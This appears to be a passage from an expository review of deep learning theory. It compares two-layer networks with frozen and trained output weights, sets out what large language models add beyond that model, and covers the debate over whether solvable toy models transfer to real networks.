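If both speeds are 1, then a_r² and ‖w_r‖² change at the same rate, 2a_r w_r·g_r. Their difference a_r² − ‖w_r‖² therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. For other speeds, the conserved quantity is

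δ_r = η_w a_r² − η_a ‖w_r‖².

If δ_r is positive, the output weight a_r can never reach zero, so it keeps its sign even as it trains. Fixing the signs in advance therefore places no extra restriction on such a network.

With a frozen outer layer, the law reduces to a_r being constant, and the length of w_r is no longer linked to a_r. This removes a form of acceleration. Suppose a_r and ‖w_r‖ both start at 0.1, and g_r has length 1 and points along w_r. If both layers train at speed 1, a_r and ‖w_r‖ grow as 0.1eᵗ, and the neuron's contribution a_r‖w_r‖ reaches 1 at t = 2.3. If a_r is frozen at 0.1, ‖w_r‖ grows only linearly, and the contribution reaches 1 at t = 99.

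Exponential growth also magnifies differences between neurons. When the first neuron's contribution reaches 1, a second neuron with a push of 0.9 has a contribution of 0.63, compared with 0.90 if the outer layer is frozen. Freezing the outer layer of a ReLU network therefore removes one cause of long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. With a quadratic activation this cause remains, because σ' grows with the inner weights.

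The law is exact only for gradient flow. Finite steps and random batches break it, and weight decay of strength λ on both layers shrinks δ_r as exp(−2λt) when the speeds are equal.

### Unequal starting scales

Because δ_r stays constant, an initial imbalance between the layers affects all of training. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) use this in *Get rich quick* to explain when features form quickly. They call an initialisation upstream if δ_r is positive, so that the inner layer learns faster, and downstream if δ_r is negative.

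When both speeds equal 1, the direction of w_r turns at a rate proportional to a_r/‖w_r‖, and the neuron's contribution grows at a rate proportional to a_r² + ‖w_r‖². The table gives both rates for neurons that all start with a contribution of 0.01.

| Start | a_r | ‖w_r‖ | Turning rate | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, δ_r = 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Balanced, δ_r = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
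| Downstream, δ_r = −1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Frozen outer layer | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

An upstream neuron turns towards a useful direction long before its contribution is large. A balanced neuron also turns before it grows, but much more slowly. A downstream neuron grows while it still points in its random starting direction, so the network fits the data with its initial features.

The last row matches the first, so freezing the outer layer is an extreme form of upstream training. But freezing it does not guarantee that the inner vectors turn quickly. In the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, the output weights have size 1/√m once we absorb c into them, and the inner vectors are long, so they turn very slowly and the network is lazy.

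Kunin and colleagues tested these starting values by training a 50-neuron student network to match a three-neuron teacher. With two-dimensional inputs and 20 examples, the student's vectors lined up closely with the teacher's directions when training began from an upstream start, but not from a downstream one. With 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 examples, small upstream starts gave the lowest test error.

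In a linear network, an upstream start instead makes training lazy, as freezing the outer layer does. In a ReLU network, the tangent kernel changes whenever neurons switch on or off. Turning a neuron's weight vector of length 0.01 through a right angle moves it by only 0.014, but switches the neuron on or off for half of all inputs. Feature learning therefore depends on how far a weight vector moves relative to its length.

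The same adjustment affected larger networks. Kunin and colleagues scaled down the initial embedding weights of a one-layer transformer, less than 6% of its parameters, and it grokked modular arithmetic considerably sooner. In an image classifier, changing the scale of the first layer changed how smooth its filters became, but test accuracy stayed about the same.

### Frozen and trained output weights side by side

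In *Escaping mediocrity*, Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) compared fixed and trained outer layers on the target (u·x)², whose information exponent is 2. The student's output is the average of a_r(w_r·x)² over its m neurons, and its inner vectors have fixed length. With every a_r frozen at 1, they calculated that the number of examples online gradient descent needs to leave the initial plateau grows as d log d at every width. With noiseless labels and the best learning rates, an infinitely wide student needs about a sixth as many examples as a single neuron, so extra neurons reduce the number only by a constant factor.

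They then trained the output weights too, in simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and 20 or 50 neurons. The largest overlap between a neuron and u began to rise at nearly the same time as when the output weights were fixed.

A short calculation suggests why. On the plateau the neurons have almost no overlap with u, so the output weights can do little except rescale the output. Their best common value is m/(m + 2), which is 0.91 for 20 neurons and 0.96 for 50. Each overlap grows at a rate proportional to a_r, so lowering a_r this slightly from 1 hardly delays the escape.

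After the plateau, the two networks behaved differently. Trained output weights may concentrate on a few neurons or stay nearly equal. Arnaboldi and colleagues do not claim that both networks finish learning at the same time.

A second comparison shows that training the outer layer can also change features that have already formed. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained two-layer networks to distinguish synthetic images whose pixels vary over shorter or longer distances. With a frozen outer layer, about half the neurons developed localised receptive fields, meaning that their inner weights were large only in one small region of the image, as in the filters of convolutional networks. This happened only when the images had sharp edges. Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels produced only wave-like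 weights.

For the paired runs, they used 20 neurons and inputs with 100 pixels in a row. They measured localisation by

Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)²,

which is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 0.01 if it is spread evenly over 100. With frozen output weights, the localised fields stayed stable. With trained output weights, some neurons localised early and then acquired an additional wave across the whole input. The stable fields of the frozen network are therefore only a passing stage when both layers train. Ingrosso and Goldt do not identify the cause.

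The number of directions in which the inner weights move seems to depend less on whether the outer layer is trained. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, study networks with K outputs, such as one for each class. If the inner weights start small and the activation is smooth, σ'(w_r·x) is nearly the same for every neuron and input. The inner layer's gradient is then close to a rank-K matrix, because every error signal passes through the K rows of output weights. This limits the rank of each step whether or not those rows change.

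Their theorem does need a frozen outer layer and inputs that vary equally in every direction. It bounds how far each step can move the inner weights outside a fixed subspace of about 2K dimensions, where K is the number of classes. This subspace depends only on the initial weights and the first gradient. With 784 input pixels and 10 classes, it has about 20 dimensions.

When all the layers of four-layer networks were trained, the weights again moved mostly within small subspaces, though less so with the optimisers Adam and Muon. The effect was weaker for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues also trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Networks restricted to the predicted subspaces nearly matched the test accuracy of the full networks, while those restricted to random subspaces did noticeably worse.

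### When the outer layer learns faster

Standard initialisation already gives the outer layer an advantage. Its weights have size about 1/√m, much smaller than the inner weights, so most neurons have a negative δ_r. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) proves that this initialisation can leave training stuck at a poor solution.

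Their networks have one-dimensional inputs and a trainable bias in each neuron, which sets the position of its kink. All biases start at zero, so all kinks start at x = 0. One of their examples has six data points:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A network with six neurons can fit these points exactly, but only if some kinks move in among the points. The outer layer quickly fits the best straight line on each side of zero, and the kinks then stop before reaching any data. Here both lines are y = 0, so the mean squared error never falls below 2, the error of a network that always outputs zero. The probability of this failure approaches 1 as the network widens.

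The theorem of Du and colleagues does not rule this out. When every kink is at zero, the linearised network can represent only two straight lines, which have four adjustable numbers in total. The tangent kernel therefore has a zero eigenvalue on six points. Holzmüller and Steinwart suggest training the inner layer faster and starting the kinks at random positions.

*Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) studies the extreme case where the outer layer trains 1/ε times as fast as the inner one and ε is small. Their network is infinitely wide, and the labels follow a single-index model. The inner vectors have length 1, so the conservation law above does not apply.

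Let s_r be the overlap of neuron r with the hidden direction. The network reproduces the degree-k part of the target when the average of a_r s_rᵏ reaches the right value. In infinitely many dimensions, all the overlaps start at zero, and the network learns the parts in order:

1. The constant part depends only on the average output weight, which the fast outer layer corrects in a time of order ε log(1/ε).
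2. The linear part depends on the average of a_r s_r. At first a_r grows at a rate proportional to s_r/ε, and s_r at a rate proportional to a_r. Both therefore grow exponentially at a rate of order 1/√ε, and the network learns this part in a time of order √ε log(1/ε).
3. By then the output weights are about ε^(−1/4) and the overlaps about ε^(1/4). Learning of the quadratic part begins on a time scale of ε^(1/4).

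With ε = 0.0001 and the constants from the target and activation set to 1, these times are about 0.001, 0.02 and 0.1. When the linear part becomes correct, the typical overlap is only about 0.1, because output weights of about 10 compensate for it. If the output weights were frozen at 1, the overlaps would have to reach 1 to produce the same linear part. A fast outer layer therefore lets the network fit part of the target with poorly aligned neurons. If the outer layer is frozen, the inner layer has to align, and the network can never correct the constant part if the inner vectors also have fixed length.

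Berthier, Montanari and Zhou derived the first two times in 2023 by a non-rigorous method, and Gerbelot and Mourrat proved them. For the quadratic part, the 2023 calculation left out what the network had already learned. The new analysis shows that this is a mistake, because the network has to preserve the averages of a_r and a_r s_r while it learns the next part. In simulations, a small share of the neurons grew much larger and the rest changed to compensate.

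The theorem describes only the beginning of this third stage. In the simulations, all three stages were clearly separate only when the outer layer learned at least 100,000 times as fast as the inner one, which is far from ordinary training.

### Which results survive

The table combines these comparisons with those from earlier sections. "Open" means the works discussed here cover only one of the two cases.

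| Result | When both layers train | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide networks reach zero training error | Survives | Du and colleagues proved it, with a slightly larger width |
| A finite network stays close to the infinite one at all times | Probably survives | Glasgow and Bruna sketch a proof |
| Extra neurons barely shorten the plateau for a quadratic target | Probably survives | Arnaboldi and colleagues found similar escape times in simulations |
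| Inner weights move mainly within a small subspace | Appears to survive | Xu and colleagues observed it in four-layer networks |
| Loss falls as a power of time and width | Survives if output weights follow the lengths of the inner vectors | Ren and colleagues obtained the same exponents as for a frozen outer layer |
| Surplus neurons raise the error on noisy labels | Reverses for erf; no dependence on width for ReLU and linear networks | Goldt and colleagues |
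| Small output weights prevent a network from fitting noise | Reverses after long training | Montanari and Urbani |
| Localised receptive fields are stable | Reverses | Ingrosso and Goldt compared paired runs |
| Time to specialise in networks as wide as their inputs | Open | The theory of Zhou and colleagues assumes frozen output weights |
| Examples per dimension needed to find hard directions | Open | Montanari and Wang fix the output weights |
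| Neurons learn waves in modular addition | Occurs; the frozen case is open | All the small networks described earlier trained both layers |

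## What large trained models have that the two-layer model lacks

Even with both layers trained, the two-layer model is far simpler than a large language model. Yet language models do contain two-layer networks. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a two-layer network, which processes each position separately by computing

Σ a_r σ(w_r·h).

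The vector h represents the text at one position, and each a_r is now also a vector. "Overparameterised" here means having more neurons than a task needs, and how many it needs depends heavily on the architecture.

The two-layer model receives fixed inputs, whereas h comes from lower layers that are also learning. A neuron's response therefore changes during training by about

Δw·h + w·Δh,

and two-layer theory describes only the first term. Under μP the activity of every layer changes by about 1, so the second term is as large as the first, and widening the network does not remove it. The layers above also train, so the errors that reach this block change for reasons outside it.

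To see how much this can matter, suppose L single weights are multiplied together in a chain. All start at 0.1, and the training error falls by 1 for each unit increase in their product. Each weight then follows dw/dt = w^(L−1).

| Trainable weights in the chain | Time to grow from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 49.5 |

Longer chains of weights take longer to start learning, and a small difference in the training signal then makes a larger difference to when each feature appears. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved the full version of this problem for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation function. These networks first learn the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs. Simon and colleagues list greater depth, small initial weights and noisier gradients among the factors that strengthen this tendency.

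### Functions that need depth

Some functions are cheap for a deep network and extremely expensive for a shallow one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents a theorem of this kind by Telgarsky that uses the tent map,

T(z) = 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − 1/2).

The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it if they also receive a constant input. Applying T twice gives two peaks, and applying it k times gives a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth. A network with k hidden layers of two neurons each can compute this sawtooth, so 20 layers, with 40 neurons in total, are enough for 524,288 teeth.

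The output of a two-layer ReLU network with a single input is piecewise linear, with at most one kink per neuron. If no kink falls inside a tooth of the sawtooth target, the network's best fit there is the constant 1/2, which has a mean squared error of 1/12. A network with 262,144 neurons leaves at least half of 524,288 teeth without a kink, so its error is at least 1/24, half the error of always outputting 1/2. Training the outer layer doesn't lower this bound, because each neuron still adds at most one kink.

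The sawtooth is an artificial target, and the argument concerns what networks can represent. It leaves open whether gradient descent would find the 40-neuron solution.

### What a third layer can learn

For learning, the evidence comes from targets built in two stages. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features*, study labels of the form

y = g(x·A₁x, …, x·A_r x),

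where each x·A_i x is a quadratic function of the whole input, r is much smaller than d, and g is a polynomial of degree p. Each quadratic feature can involve all d directions, so finding a few directions is no longer enough.

Their network has three layers. They leave the innermost layer at its random starting values, take one gradient step on the middle layer, and then train the outer layer on new data. About d⁴ examples are enough to find the quadratic features, whatever the degree of g. Kernel methods need about d^(2p). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the following numbers for d = 100:

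| Degree of g | Kernel methods | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |

The exponent 4 can be understood by counting dimensions. The random first layer gives the middle layer all products of two input coordinates, about d²/2 in total. Each quadratic feature is a single direction in this larger space, so the third layer turns the search for a quadratic feature into the search for a direction. As described earlier, one gradient step needs up to dᵏ examples to find a direction whose lowest term has degree k. The theorem assumes that the target has almost no part linear in the quadratic features, so k = 2, and replacing d by d² gives d⁴. If there is one quadratic feature and the target has a linear part, then k = 1 and the same count gives d², which matches a 2023 result that the paper cites.

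Once the network has found the features, the number of additional examples it needs to learn a different g does not depend on d. Pretraining is valuable for the same reason, on a larger scale.

However, the comparison is with kernel methods, which a two-layer network that learns features might also beat. The theorem therefore shows that three layers can learn hierarchical features efficiently, but it doesn't prove that two layers cannot. It also requires about d⁶ neurons in the first hidden layer, or 10¹² for d = 100, and one term in its error bound shrinks only as d^(−1/6).

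### Selecting among inputs

Language often requires a model to look something up. Suppose the input has 100 slots, each containing a different key and a value between 0 and 1. The model also receives one of these keys as a query and must return the value stored with it. Each of the 1,000 possible keys has a one-hot code.

Attention solves this directly by taking the inner product of the query with each slot's key, which is 1 for the matching slot and 0 for the rest. Multiplying these products by 10 before the softmax gives the matching slot 99.6% of the weight, so the weighted average of the values is almost exactly the right answer. The comparison uses the same weights for every slot, so longer lists need no extra parameters.

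A two-layer ReLU network can do the task too, even with all its output weights frozen at 1. It can use one neuron for every slot j and key k, with output

max(0, v_j + [slot j holds k] + [the query is k] − 2),

where v_j is the value in slot j and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The neuron returns v_j if both statements are true and zero if either is false. But this takes 100,000 neurons. A cleverer network might need fewer, since this is only one construction.

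The larger disadvantage is in learning. If keys and slots are random, only one example in 100,000 is relevant to the neuron for a particular slot and key. Attention applies what it learns about one slot to all of them, so it can use every example with a given query, or one in 1,000, wherever the key is stored.

Theorists have also begun to solve models of attention. Simon and colleagues cite several, along with models of induction heads, which are attention patterns that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Researchers discovered induction heads in trained transformers, and theorists then built simplified models to explain how they form. These models are mostly separate from the two-layer results, so they do not describe what happens when attention and two-layer networks train together.

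### Data with structure

In most of the two-layer theorems, the inputs are isotropic Gaussians, so all the structure is in the labels. According to Simon and colleagues, real images and sounds share power-law spectra, sparse patterns and structure at many scales, and word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, which is also a power law. Such differences can change what a network learns. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, localised receptive fields depended on sharp edges in the images.

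Text and images also have hierarchical structure, in which small parts combine into larger ones. A made-up grammar with eight symbols shows why this matters. Each symbol can expand into any of four pairs of symbols, and no two symbols share a pair, so the expansion can always be reversed. We start with one symbol as the class label and repeatedly expand every symbol, using a new set of rules at each level.

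| Levels | Length of the string | Possible strings per class | Rules to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,384 | 96 |
| 4 | 16 | About 1.1 billion | 128 |

At four levels, there are far too many strings for a learner to learn each one separately, but a learner that discovers the rules has only 128 things to learn. A deep network could in principle reverse one level of expansion per layer. The table only counts possibilities, so it does not show that gradient descent finds the rules or how many examples it would need. It does show how inputs can have a short description, which isotropic Gaussian inputs lack.

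Input structure also matters more when there are no separate labels. A language model predicts the next token, so the same text supplies both the inputs and the targets. A theory with structureless inputs and labels from a hidden teacher has no counterpart to this.

### Steps that are too large for gradient flow

Many of the calculations so far use gradient flow, but Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that real steps are often too large for gradient flow to approximate them well. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness of the loss. The sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, the stability limit for a learning rate η on a quadratic loss, and then stayed there, in a regime called the edge of stability. With η = 0.01, for example, it would level off at about 200.

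A linear neuron trained on one example partly explains why training does not diverge there. Suppose the loss is ½(aw − 1)² and training starts at a = 5 and w = 0.21 with η = 0.1, so the limit 2/η is 20.

If we freeze a, the curvature is a² = 25, whatever the value of w. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the error flips sign and grows without limit.

If we train both weights, the error also grows at first. But a step with error e = aw − 1 multiplies a² − w² by

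1 − η²e².

Gradient flow would conserve this difference, as described in the previous section. Large oscillations shrink it instead, which moves the weights to a flatter part of the loss. In this example the error reaches about 4 and then decays. The weights settle near a = 3.57 and w = 0.28, where the sharpness is 12.8, well below the limit.

Freezing the outer layer can remove the mechanism that keeps training stable. For a ReLU network with a frozen outer layer and squared loss, the loss is piecewise quadratic, and its curvature changes only when neurons switch on or off. This example does not reproduce the slow rise in sharpness that precedes this stabilisation in real networks. Theorists have proved that such a rise happens in deep linear networks, but according to Simon and colleagues, it still has no quantitative explanation in realistic ones.

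It may be possible to correct gradient flow so that it describes training accurately. Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 how oscillations generally push the weights towards lower curvature. Cohen and colleagues found in 2025 that gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely matches the whole course of training in realistic networks, for several optimisers. That work used the full training set at every step, and nobody has fully extended it to the small random batches used to train language models.

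### Optimisers that rescale each step

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar adaptive method. The size of these methods' updates is largely independent of the size of the gradient, so a network trained with them might not learn strong features before weak ones, as two-layer theory repeatedly finds.

Suppose two weights both start at 1 and should reach 0, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 corrects the first in one step but needs 458 steps to bring the second down to 0.01. If every step instead has length 0.01 and only its sign depends on the gradient, both weights reach 0 after 100 steps, so neither is learned before the other.

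This is an extreme case, because real optimisers rescale only approximately and each weight usually contributes to several features. The order of learning can remain the same, as it did when Bonnaire and colleagues used Adam on synthetic data.

Adaptive methods also need a different rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size, the number of examples per step. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the learning rate should quadruple when the batch size does, but Malladi and colleagues argued in 2022 that it should only double for adaptive methods. Nobody can explain why Adam and Muon consistently do better than simpler methods on large language models, and Simon and colleagues count this among the main open problems.

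### Training in stages

The two-layer model trains once, on one kind of data. Language models usually train in three stages, which Nguyen describes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. They first learn to predict the next token, then developers fine-tune them on instructions, and finally reinforcement learning makes them more likely to give the answers that human evaluators prefer.

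Reinforcement learning differs from everything described so far because the model learns from its own answers. It can only reinforce a good answer that it sometimes produces. Let p be the probability of the right answer, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and train the single parameter z. If the data shows the model the right answer and we use the usual logarithmic loss, then

dz/dt = 1 − p.

If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, and we maximise the average reward, then

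dz/dt = p(1 − p).

The extra factor p makes a great difference when the model starts out badly:

| Initial probability of the right answer | Time to reach 50% from examples | Time to reach 50% from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 14.8 | About 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 13.3 |

While p is small, the reward equation becomes dp/dt ≈ p². The same equation describes escape from the plateau for a single-index target with information exponent 3, so the long wait is mathematically equivalent to that plateau. Pretraining that raises p to 10% removes almost all of this wait.

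A one-parameter model ignores much of what happens in practice, including interference between tasks and rewards for partly correct answers. But it shows that the result of one training stage can determine whether the next succeeds at all. The theory of near-linear fine-tuning likewise starts from a model that has useful features from earlier training. Simon and colleagues call for better solvable models and include self-supervised and reinforcement learning among the settings these should cover.

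### The defence of solvable models

Solvable models like the two-layer network leave out much of what large models have, but Simon and colleagues value them because they suggest mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. They expect a full account of language models to take a long time, and argue that "local theories" of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Their examples include rules for scaling hyperparameters, optimisers motivated by theory, and methods that use the tangent kernel to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

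They concede that there is no common framework. Specifically, their two main solvable models each leave out one kind of nonlinearity. Deep linear networks are linear in the data, and kernel methods are linear in the parameters. Only a few special cases have both kinds of nonlinearity, including some of the two-layer networks described earlier.

One regularity does appear in both small and large networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that after training, the first-layer weight matrix W approximately satisfies

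WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a two-layer network that has learned a single-index target h(u·x), this gradient always points along u. The formula then predicts that the weights also lie along u, as the theory of feature learning does. In larger networks the rule is inexact, but it often predicts the leading directions of WᵀW well, and similar rules hold in deeper layers. Its explanation is still incomplete.

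The defence also depends on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. A benefit that only finite size could provide would refute it. The earlier finding that moderately wide networks beat infinitely wide ones under the lazy scaling does not refute it, because infinite networks can also learn features under the 1/m scaling.

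### The case that the results do not transfer

Critics reply that the simplifications that make a model solvable also remove the features that matter. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, calls the result a "transfer gap" and argues that theorems about infinite width or noiseless labels rarely predict anything measurable in a real model, so experiments cannot prove them wrong. Nguyen adds that real data is too complex and noisy to meet the assumptions these theorems need. He contrasts this with gravity, which works the same way on Earth and in the Moon's orbit.

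Another complaint is that this kind of theory has mainly reproduced facts that experimenters already knew. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. μP is the notable exception, though even that rule can come from experiments or rough calculations with toy models. According to Nguyen, explaining a known result is weak evidence because several mechanisms may fit the same behaviour, and researchers often propose one only after seeing the result.

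This criticism applies to some of the evidence in earlier sections, such as the Fourier features in language models, which researchers found before the theory that explains how small networks learn them. It is less convincing against μP, which predicted that the best learning rate would stop shifting with width. Engineers would have noticed immediately if that prediction had failed. The reviewer partly conceded this within days, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the literature on infinite width, the reviewer accepted that it had made cumulative progress and that experiments had confirmed some of its predictions, but a theory of why networks generalise, or of which features they learn, still seemed far off.

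According to the same post, the 1/m scaling came from two-layer networks, but much of the mathematics behind μP came from a separate study of how signals pass through deep networks at initialisation.

The reviewer's counterexample also supports using simple models. Toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, led to tools for examining language models, and at least one leading developer uses these tools in production. The reviewer considers these toy models more productive than all of deep learning theory, although their mathematics is much simpler, so the example counts more against elaborate theorems than against small networks.

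### Is a theory of data the missing part?

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could fit random labels. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts that one network reached 95.2% accuracy on the ImageNet training set after the researchers had randomised its labels. The same network and training method generalise well with the true labels. Any explanation of generalisation must therefore take the data into account, as well as the network and the training method.

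A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* goes further, arguing that if sophisticated theories of training still fail to explain the best language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. Writing Ruby code resembles writing Python code more than it resembles designing a jet turbine, but no current theory derives this from the tasks themselves.

The reviewer answers that data cannot be the whole explanation either, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. The learner must have tendencies that suit the data. Simon and colleagues similarly want a theory of both the structure in data and how models learn it. This seems right. In the lookup task above, for example, the regularity is in the data, but attention can exploit it far more efficiently than a plain two-layer network can.

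There is not yet a satisfactory theory of data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* names single-index models as the closest attempt, since they express the idea that only a few directions in the data matter. If so, the two-layer literature already contains the best available starting point. But a single-index model describes how labels depend on inputs, not the structure of the inputs themselves.

### How idealised models can explain

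Philosophers of science have long studied models that leave out most of what they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes several overlapping kinds, including toy, minimal and exploratory models. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Reutlinger and colleagues divide toy models into embedded ones, which belong to an established theory, and autonomous ones, which are largely independent of any theory.

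The two-layer network is arguably an embedded toy model, meaning one that falls under a well-established theory, because gradient descent follows known equations in networks of every size. We can therefore state exactly which parts of a large model it omits, an advantage over toy models in fields where the basic laws are uncertain, though the omissions may still matter.

Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is a lack of evidence connecting the two, rather than the model's complexity. Her subject is scientists who use neural networks to study other phenomena, but the same reasoning implies that a model's simplicity does not by itself provide understanding. For μP, the experiments on learning rates supply the connecting evidence. Many other two-layer results are mathematically complete but lack such evidence.

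Diaz-Rodriguez suggests a way to test whether a mechanism in the simple model also operates in a large one. Researchers would derive a "signature" from the simple model, a pattern that the large model should show if it shares the mechanism, and design an experiment to detect it. Feature unlearning would be a good candidate. The two-layer theory predicts that when a network starts to memorise noise, it loses its non-linear features and its output weights grow. One could train a language model repeatedly on a small set of texts and measure both quantities as its loss on new text begins to rise. If the loss rose without either change, this explanation of overfitting would not apply to that model.
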